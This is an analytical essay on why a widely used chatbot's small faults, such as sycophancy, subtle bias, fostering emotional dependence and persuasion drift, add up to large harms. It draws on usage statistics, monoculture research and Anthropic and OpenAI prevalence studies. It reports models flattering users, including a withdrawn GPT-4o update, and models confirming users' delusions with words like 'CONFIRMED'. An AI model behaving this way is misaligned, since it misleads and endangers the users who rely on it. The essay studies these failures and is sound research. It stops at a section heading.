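# When reach rather than capability makes a model's misalignment dangerous

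## What does it mean for a model to be dangerous because of its reach?

A chatbot that slightly flatters a billion people does little harm to any one of them in a single conversation, but it is dangerous because so many people rely on the same slightly faulty adviser. An AI model with no public users but the skill to break into computer systems is dangerous because it could do serious harm in a single afternoon. Much research on AI safety starts from what the most powerful models could do. The flattering chatbot raises the separate question of how much weight to give a small fault that hundreds of millions of people encounter every week.

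Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in ways its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. It includes mundane habits as well as alarming ones. For example, a model that praises bad business plans is misaligned if its developer wanted honest advice. Capability is what a model can do at its best, regardless of who uses it, such as writing working attack code or passing a medical exam. Reach is how many people a model talks to, how often, and on what subjects.

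A rough way to tell whether a model's danger comes from its reach or its capability is to imagine the same model, with the same faults, having only a hundred users. If most of the danger would disappear, it came from reach, but if those users (or one thief with a copy of the model) could still cause a catastrophe, it came from capability. Many models would show some of each, because the companies with the largest audiences also build some of the most capable models. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, presents this combination as a business advantage in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), writing that the company's broad reach gives new capabilities "a direct route to customers".

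### How many people, how often, and about what

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, has far more users than its rivals. It had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). By late April 2025 it had 500 million, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced the withdrawal of an update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The count reached 800 million in October 2025 and had passed 900 million by 27 February 2026, the date of OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In mid-2026 it was just under a billion, according to internal company figures that TNW relays from The Information. OpenAI announced the latest figure, 1.2 billion a week, on 29 September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It was still giving that figure in early December, when DoNews'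 *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* added that more than 100 million of those users pay.

Other billion-user figures from the same year measure different things. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT reached a billion *monthly* users in May 2026. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month, so it is normally higher than a weekly one. On 31 July, OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" for the whole company. *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that this total covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and a workplace product named ChatGPT Work. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI had not specified whether the figure was weekly or monthly. Friar resolved this in September by reporting more than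 one billion *weekly* users across the company's products. The difference between ChatGPT's count and the company's is small in any case. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) lists over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and, separately, over 35 million for ChatGPT Work and Codex.

None of these numbers is a count of distinct people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, according to which the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, may be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion represents. OpenAI also quotes the figure to advertisers, which gives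 it a reason to prefer a generous method. The recent pace of growth is another reason for some caution. ChatGPT took about five months to go from 900 million to nearly a billion, then added some 200 million in about two. Students returning in September and a change in counting could each explain part of that. Still, if a third of the total were duplicates, 800 million people would remain.

The number of users is only one part of reach, and frequency matters as much. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day as of July 2025, when the chatbot had roughly 700 million weekly users. That works out at almost four messages per user per day, though the average hides a lopsided distribution: adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. By November 2025 users were spending 17 minutes a day in the app, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*,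 or about a hundred hours a year for anyone who keeps it up. Use also deepens with time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at the start. (The calculation leaves out people who signed up and then sent nothing for 28 days, so it describes those who took to the product.)

What people ask about is harder to measure. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, and more than 70% of all use was unrelated to work. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classes 49% of messages as "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% as "Doing" (such as drafting a text or a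 program) and 11% as "Expressing" (mostly personal reflection and play). A 2026 paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, looked at users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with a sample that leans young, at least in India. Personal matters other than coursework accounted for between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country.

It is hard to judge stakes from categories like these, since "practical guidance" can mean how long to boil an egg or whether to leave a husband. Health is the clearest case where the stakes are often high. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask health-related questions each week. ChatGPT had about a billion users at the time, so the weekly prevalence was near 30%. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations in which something occurs in a given period, and it matters which of the two a figure refers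 to. If a third of users ask about their health in a week, health may still be a small share of all conversations, because most of those people also ask about many other things.

### How a chatbot gets its habits, and how everyone gets the same ones

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of answering. Next they train it on examples of good replies. Then the model writes many replies, a scoring system grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from paid raters who compare two replies, from a second model that predicts what raters would choose, or from an automatic check, such as whether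 a piece of code runs. It can also come from the public. OpenAI, for example, teaches its models to apply its written principles, the Model Spec, partly through "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback".

A small bias in the reward signal can produce a larger one in the model. Suppose a user submits an amateur poem and the model is equally likely to give an honest reply or a gushing one, but the gushing reply scores 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 because people click thumbs-up on praise a little more often. In the textbook version of this training, the odds of one reply against the other change by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the difference in score and β is a setting that limits how far training may pull the model from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the gushing reply goes from 50% of answers to 62%. The numbers are invented and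 real training only approximates the formula, but the model can become more flattering without anybody at the company wanting it to, as long as the score rewards flattery somewhat and the training works.

Companies can look for such problems before a full release with an A/B test, in which they give two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Whether the test catches a problem depends on what the company measures. If it counts thumbs-up clicks, it will miss a model's gushing, because the gushing version gets more of them.

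When a company puts new weights on its servers, each user's next message goes to the new model. The user installs nothing and may not notice. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it released the new one to all users and to outside developers who build on its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI changed the model's style to make it more natural in everyday conversation and less likely to use bullet points, as its *Model Release Notes* (2026) report.

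"All users at once" needs some qualification. Axios notes that paying customers could keep the older default for three months, and some personalization features went to subscribers first. But DoNews puts personal subscriptions at just over 50 million in February 2026, against 900 million weekly users, so more than nine in ten users could not keep the older default. Other releases are gradual. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an October model for ChatGPT Work and Codex that reached accounts in stages and only on certain paid plans. Users can also give the chatbot standing instructions about its manner. In practice, then, a new default spreads over days or weeks and varies somewhat between users, which is still very fast for a change to an adviser used by hundreds of millions of people.

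Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables several supposedly independent parts together. In chatbots, it is a fault that affects many users together because they all use the same model. Human advisers have different bad habits, so a client who doubts one adviser can ask another. But two friends who compare the advice they got from ChatGPT may think they have two opinions when they have something closer to one. The advantage of a shared model is that a company that finds the fault can remove it for everybody nearly as quickly as it introduced it, while no medical association can correct its doctors' habits that quickly.

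### Four failures, and what each is a failure of

Two of the failures that matter most at large scale, sycophancy and subtle bias, are properties of the model. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. For example, a man asks whether to put his savings into his cousin's restaurant, and the chatbot praises the plan although his own figures show a loss. Subtle bias is a small, consistent slant that no single answer reveals. A chatbot might suggest salary requests two percent lower to applicants with foreign-sounding names, while each suggestion looks reasonable. Researchers can find both failures without observing real users, by sending the model carefully varied questions and comparing the replies. A systematic search of this kind for misaligned behaviour, before or after release, is called an alignment audit.

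The other two are effects on people. Emotional dependence, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or duties. For example, a student might talk to a chatbot every night and stop answering her friends' calls. Persuasion drift is a gradual shift in users' beliefs from repeated contact with a model that leans one way. A voter might ask about taxes every few weeks and after a year hold roughly the view that the answers favoured, without remembering any argument that persuaded him. To detect these effects, researchers have to study users over time and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less or used a different version. They often report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have an SD of 10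 points, a chatbot that raises the average by one point has an effect of 0.1 SD.

An effect on a user does not by itself prove that the model is misaligned. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a survey that finds heavy users lonelier than light ones does not establish whether the chatbot contributed. Even when the chatbot is the cause, it may have behaved just as everybody wanted. A widower can grow attached to a model that is patient, honest and quick to suggest that he ring his daughter, and someone can give up a false belief about vaccines after a month of accurate answers that consistently lean towards the evidence. To attribute an effect to misalignment, a researcher needs to find both a misaligned tendency in the model and a change in the person, and needs some reason to think that the tendency produced the change. A model can also be misaligned and do hardly any harm, as when a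 sycophantic model's users ignore its praise.

Whether a model counts as misaligned also depends on whose endorsement matters. If a company designs a companion chatbot to make people attached to it, the attachment is what the developer intended, so calling it misalignment depends on whether the users would endorse it. A user's own judgment may also change. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a compliment endorses it in that moment, but might not if he learned that the chatbot praises nearly everyone's poems. OpenAI drew roughly this distinction when it blamed the flattering update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A developer can easily collect a thumbs-up within seconds of a reply, but it is much harder to turn a user's opinion of a year of such replies into a reward signal.

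## How does a small fault become a large harm?

The simplest estimate of the harm from a widespread fault multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = users × relevant exposures per user × probability of failure × harm per failure

A relevant exposure is an occasion when the fault could matter. For a chatbot that endorses investments too readily, questions about money count but requests for recipes do not. The probability of failure is the share of relevant exposures in which the model gives the bad answer. Harm per failure is the average harm across all the bad answers, including the many that users ignore.

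Suppose a billion people each ask a model ten questions a year about what to do with their money, and one answer in a thousand endorses a bad investment. That makes ten million bad endorsements a year. If one in 200 of those leads a user to lose $1,000, the average harm per bad endorsement is $5 and the total is $50 million a year, or five cents per user. If the same model had only a hundred users, they would lose a total of $5 a year on average.

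Of the four numbers, companies regularly publish only the number of users. The number of relevant exposures can change quickly even if the model does not. For example, OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask health questions, up from just over 230 million when *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cited its figure in March, though the two counts may not define health questions the same way. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who could be wrong by a factor of three about each of the other three numbers could be wrong about the total by a factor of 27.

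### Harm compared with what?

People took bad advice before chatbots existed, so a count of bad outcomes among users overstates the harm the chatbot caused. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that people who now get their health information from TikTok would probably be safer switching to ChatGPT or Gemini, even though chatbots harm some users.

The right comparison for measuring a model's harm depends on the decision being made. Suppose 1,000 people have a worrying symptom. If they rely on videos, 50 of them wrongly decide not to see a doctor. If they use a chatbot that flatters them, 20 make that mistake, and if the same chatbot doesn't flatter them, 10 do. The flattering chatbot prevents 30 mistakes compared with the videos, which matters to a government considering a ban. But the flattery itself causes 10 mistakes, which matters to a developer deciding whether to fix it. Since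 misalignment is a fault in the model, its harm is the difference between the model with the fault and the model without it.

"Worse than the alternative" can also mean either that some people end up worse off or that the average outcome is worse. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, separate the two with a hypothetical tuberculosis treatment. They score outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). Without treatment, a sixth of the patients die and the rest keep a latent infection, which scores 4. With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects (5) and half develop a highly drug-resistant infection (2). The average is 3.5 either way, yet between a third and a half of the patients end up worse off with the antibiotics than they would have been without them. A randomised trial cannot narrow that range, because no patient both takes the antibiotics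 and goes without them.

A study that finds a chatbot has no average effect on its users does not rule out harm to some of them. With a billion users, those harmed could number in the millions. Sawant and Stensrud recommend judging treatments by their average effect, partly because choosing whichever treatment harms fewer people can produce a circular ranking when there are three or more options. That seems sensible for choosing between treatments, but the average doesn't show how many people a treatment harms.

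### Independent faults and shared ones

Two faults with the same expected harm can carry very different risks. If each of a billion users independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmed, about a million people will be harmed. The standard deviation of the total is √(Np(1−p)), where N is the number of users and p is the chance of harm. Here it is about 1,000, so the total will almost certainly fall between 997,000 and 1,003,000.

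Suppose instead that a single fault has a 0.1% chance of harming all billion people. The average is still a million victims, but the actual number will be either zero or a billion, and the standard deviation is about 32 million.

Most chatbot faults probably lie in between, because users share the model but react to it differently. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would harm 1% of users. Each user again faces a 0.1% risk, and the average number harmed is again a million. But there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that about ten million people are. The standard deviation is three million, although the correlation between harm to any two users is below 0.01. With a billion users, even a correlation that small adds far more to the variation than the independent part of the risk does.

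Harm can grow faster than the number of victims, which is one reason not to treat all three cases alike even though their average is the same. For example, clinics can plan for a steady million patients a year, but not for ten million in the month after an update.

Common-cause failure is an old problem in engineering. If a plant has two pumps and each fails one time in a hundred, independent failures would disable both only one time in 10,000. If both contain the same bad seal, they could fail together close to one time in a hundred, and the second pump adds almost no safety. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, these failures have occurred in nearly all complex systems that rely on backups, and they contribute heavily to the risk from nuclear power plants. A report for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes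 how analysts group components that are especially prone to failing together, usually because they share something such as a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment.

By that standard, users of the same chatbot belong in one group. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports experiments in which ten copies of one model had about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure comes from N/(1 + (N−1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.68. With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

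Asking another company's chatbot may not help much, because different models can make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Those models are old now, but newer ones may not be more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers.

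Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer will tempt even advisers who have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. This matters when deciding whether shared training data caused the errors, but it matters less to a user who wants a second opinion, because they get the same wrong answer twice either way.

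### When everyone relies on one system

Averaging many people's guesses works well when their errors cancel out, but errors from a shared source do not cancel. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. They proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

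In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the top candidate on its list, and the other takes the best remaining candidate on its own. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets whoever the algorithm ranked second. Its own recruiter would have judged the candidates independently and might have spotted a strong one whom the algorithm underrated. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but leaves both firms worse off than if both had kept their recruiters. Each firm still does better to use it, whatever its rival does. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids this problem, since a perfect one would give the two firms the two best people.

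The mechanism depends on competition for the same thing. It could apply to a chatbot that recommends the same shares or the same flat to everybody, but someone who asks for comments on a poem loses nothing when others ask about theirs. The size of the harm is unsettled. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the losses in a hiring-market model different from Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves the question open for Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

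Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the overall quality of decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied the people those decisions affect. They use the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. To measure it, they divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of them. If all three reject the same 8%, the measure is 10. If they use one identical system, the measure is 25, because they all reject the same 20%. Each employer's rejection rate is 20% in every case, so an auditor who checked each one separately would see no difference.

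Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. Systems that shared training data generally did. Shared foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results, and in the image experiments, the systems that did not start from a shared model were the most alike in whom they failed. The experiments used small classifiers and models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The finding that homogenisation was stronger for individuals than for racial groups does seem likely to last. An audit that only compares group averages could miss people whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to their group.

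Kim and colleagues simulated the effect with language models that screen real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a mixture of language models, around 20% received none, though some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. When the simulated firms could keep making offers until they had filled their posts, the applicants who found work did best in the market where all firms used one model, because the favoured candidates received many offers and could choose the firm they liked most. The firms did worse in that market because they were less likely to hire the strongest applicants.

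### Many people at small risk

A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In a 1985 paper, "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations", the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a doctor who looks for the patients most likely to get a disease can therefore miss most of the cases. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In his figures, a mother in her early forties faced nearly 19 times the risk of a mother under 30. But women under 30 had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, because they had 78% of all babies. Women of 40 and over had 13% of those with the syndrome and only 1% of all babies.

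The pattern is common but not universal. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed people for 29 years and found that most cases arose among those at normal risk. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when most cases come from that group. A company that wants to reduce harm from a chatbot faces the same choice between changing the default model for everyone and adding protections for the users most at risk.

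Rose also explained why a cause that affects everyone is hard to find. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, a comparison of people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking, and researchers might conclude that the disease was genetic. Even when exposure varies, a cause can explain much of the total number of cases but little of the difference between individuals. Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives an example from a study of British civil servants. Smokers made up 95% of the lung cancer deaths, but age, smoking and job level together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers die of something else.

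A researcher who compares ChatGPT users with one another has a similar difficulty, because nearly all of them have been talking to the same model. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, liken research that uses only a platform's own data to a smoking study that includes only people who buy cigarettes. They suggest using changes to a platform, such as new safety filters, as natural experiments. An A/B test is better where a company is willing to run one.

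A small effect on everybody also changes the number of people at the extremes. Suppose loneliness scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so about 2.28% of people score more than two standard deviations (SD) above the average. If a chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD, which most researchers would call a very small effect, 2.87% will score above that original threshold. That is an increase of about a quarter, or six million people in a population of a billion. The proportional increase is larger at higher thresholds, with the share above three SD rising by 38%, from 0.135% to 0.187%.

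Rose returned to this idea in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), which used data from 52 populations in 32 countries. Populations with a higher average had more people at the extreme. The correlation between the two was 0.85 for blood pressure, 0.94 for body mass index and 0.97 for alcohol consumption. This supports the view that whole populations tend to move together, but does not prove that any particular influence will move them that way. A chatbot might make most people slightly lonelier and leave the loneliest unaffected, or the reverse.

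The six million people who crossed the line each moved by only 0.1 SD, and most were already close to it. If loneliness gets gradually worse as the score rises, crossing the line makes no special difference, and counting "new cases" exaggerates the harm. Counting only cases can also miss harm, because people below the line suffer too. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites an estimate by Rose that as much as three quarters of the social disability linked to depression may fall on people whose symptoms are too mild to count as a case.

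### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

Because the four-factor formula uses averages, it can greatly underestimate harm when a chatbot's heaviest users are also the people it is most likely to harm. Suppose that 99% of users have two relevant conversations a week, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. The other 1% have a hundred, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The average user then has about three such conversations a week, with an average risk per conversation of about 11 in a million. Multiplying these two averages by a billion users gives about 33,000 harms a week. Calculating the harms for each group separately and adding them gives about a million, nearly all of them in the small group.

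Some evidence suggests that the risk from chatbots is uneven in this way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* describes tests on simulated users with different mental health problems. The chatbots behaved worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users cannot be harmed, so the tests measure the chatbots' behaviour and not its effects. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 accounts from people who believe that a chatbot damaged their own or someone else's mental health. These people chose to come forward, so their accounts can show what such harm looks like but cannot be used to estimate a probability for the formula.

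Another problem is that effects can fade over time. If a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 0.01 SD every week and nothing fades, the total after a year is 0.52 SD, a substantial change. If half of the accumulated effect wears off each week, the total levels off at 0.02 SD, however long people keep using the chatbot. A laboratory study that measures opinions straight after a single conversation cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

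Other people can reduce the harm or spread it. A husband who hears his wife repeat a chatbot's bad advice may talk her out of it, unless he has asked the same chatbot. He may also act on the advice without using a chatbot himself. Parikh and colleagues stress that this kind of influence breaks a standard assumption of medical statistics, that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Spiro looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. He found no detectable influence beyond what the forecasters' own movement towards the truth would explain. But the test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after January 2023. Metaculus forecasters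 are also more accurate than the models were, so they are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot's mistakes.

Finally, some harms appear only past a certain point. If a billion people each lose a minute of sleep a night, the total loss is the same as if ten million people each lose 100 minutes, but only the ten million are likely to drive dangerously. Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use of AI may be good for people while extreme use harms them, in which case average use would be a poor guide to the harm. The point at which harm begins may be hard to identify in any one person. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point, so a reviewer who grades each reply separately could pass every one. Elections, by contrast, have an exact threshold.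 A slant that moves one vote in a thousand will not change most results, but it will reverse a very close one.

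## How often do these failures occur in real conversations?

Estimating how often a chatbot fails requires examining real conversations, and mostly only the companies have them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The estimates range from about one user in 1,400 to one in 670 each week. Both companies used classifiers, AI models that sort conversations into categories. When events are this rare, a small error in the classifier can change the estimate severalfold.

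### What Anthropic counted

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could push a person in one of these directions. A visit to a good doctor has this potential too, because the patient depends on the doctor for treatment and for an understanding of the illness, but whether the patient ends up disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that position.

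The researchers rated the potential for three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. The potential for value judgment distortion is severe when a user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, and the potential for action distortion is severe when a user lets it make many decisions in different parts of life. The reality distortion rating therefore depends mainly on what the model did, while the ratings for values and actions depend heavily on what the user asked it to do.

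The sample was 1,499,397 conversations, drawn at random from Claude's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 labels exactly and came within one step on 96%. In a separate test, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

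According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

The rate varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows 9.5%) and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in around 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore have a higher overall rate. This may apply to ChatGPT, since more than 70% of its use is unrelated to work.

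Sharma and colleagues also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Users treated the chatbot as an absolute authority in 1 in 3,900, sometimes addressing it as "Master". Disempowerment potential was generally more common when these circumstances were more severe.

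In most of the reality distortion cases, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, and it rarely invented falsehoods. Some users thought they were prophets, or that colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation. The most common subject, though, was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In the action distortion cases, users often asked Claude to write complete messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged.

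Some users appeared to believe or act on what they had been told. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so. But they had checked the classifiers for these cases on only a handful of examples, so false positives could also have inflated the figures.

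Sharma and colleagues project that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. The projection assumes that Claude's rates would hold for another company's model, users and topics. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one person absorbed in a conspiracy theory may be counted several times in a day.

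### Users' ratings and the rise over time

Claude's users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these conversations. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

But ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its value judgments, against their own values. Part of this reversal follows from the method, since the classifiers looked for expressions of regret, and someone who regrets a message Claude wrote is unlikely to click thumbs-up. More worryingly, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, probably because they did not realise it was false.

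Ratings like these can become part of a reward signal, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies left the rate of such replies roughly unchanged, whereas selecting for raw clicks might have raised it.

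In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but they stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the increase continued over several months. Conversations also shifted towards riskier topics, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too.

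Another possible cause is a change in what people choose to rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the complaints disappear, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of risky conversations is the same. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which is a reason to doubt that the whole increase comes from newer models behaving worse.

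### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, together with the results of an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The main figures are percentages of ChatGPT's weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in ChatGPT traffic | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
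| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. These groups overlap.

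With 1.2 billion users, the same percentages would give 840,000 and 1.8 million, but they may no longer be right. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. Its February 2026 update describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gives no new prevalence figures. There is no earlier baseline either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress when it began to receive reports of users losing touch with reality.

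The weekly figure also doesn't determine what share of users show signs of suicidal planning over a year. That share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 7.5% if each week's group were an independent random draw.

The 65% to 80% reductions in undesired replies compare the updated GPT-5 with the version of 15 August 2025. A reply is undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so the term includes minor lapses as well as dangerous answers. OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired replies in ordinary traffic before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

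The clinicians compared the updated model with an older one, GPT-4o, on more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, so their percentages are not a direct check on the figures from ordinary traffic. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. If their disagreements were mostly random, they would have made the two models look more alike, and the real improvement could be larger. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports some support from outside the company, as an MIT lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

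### Why rare events are hard to count

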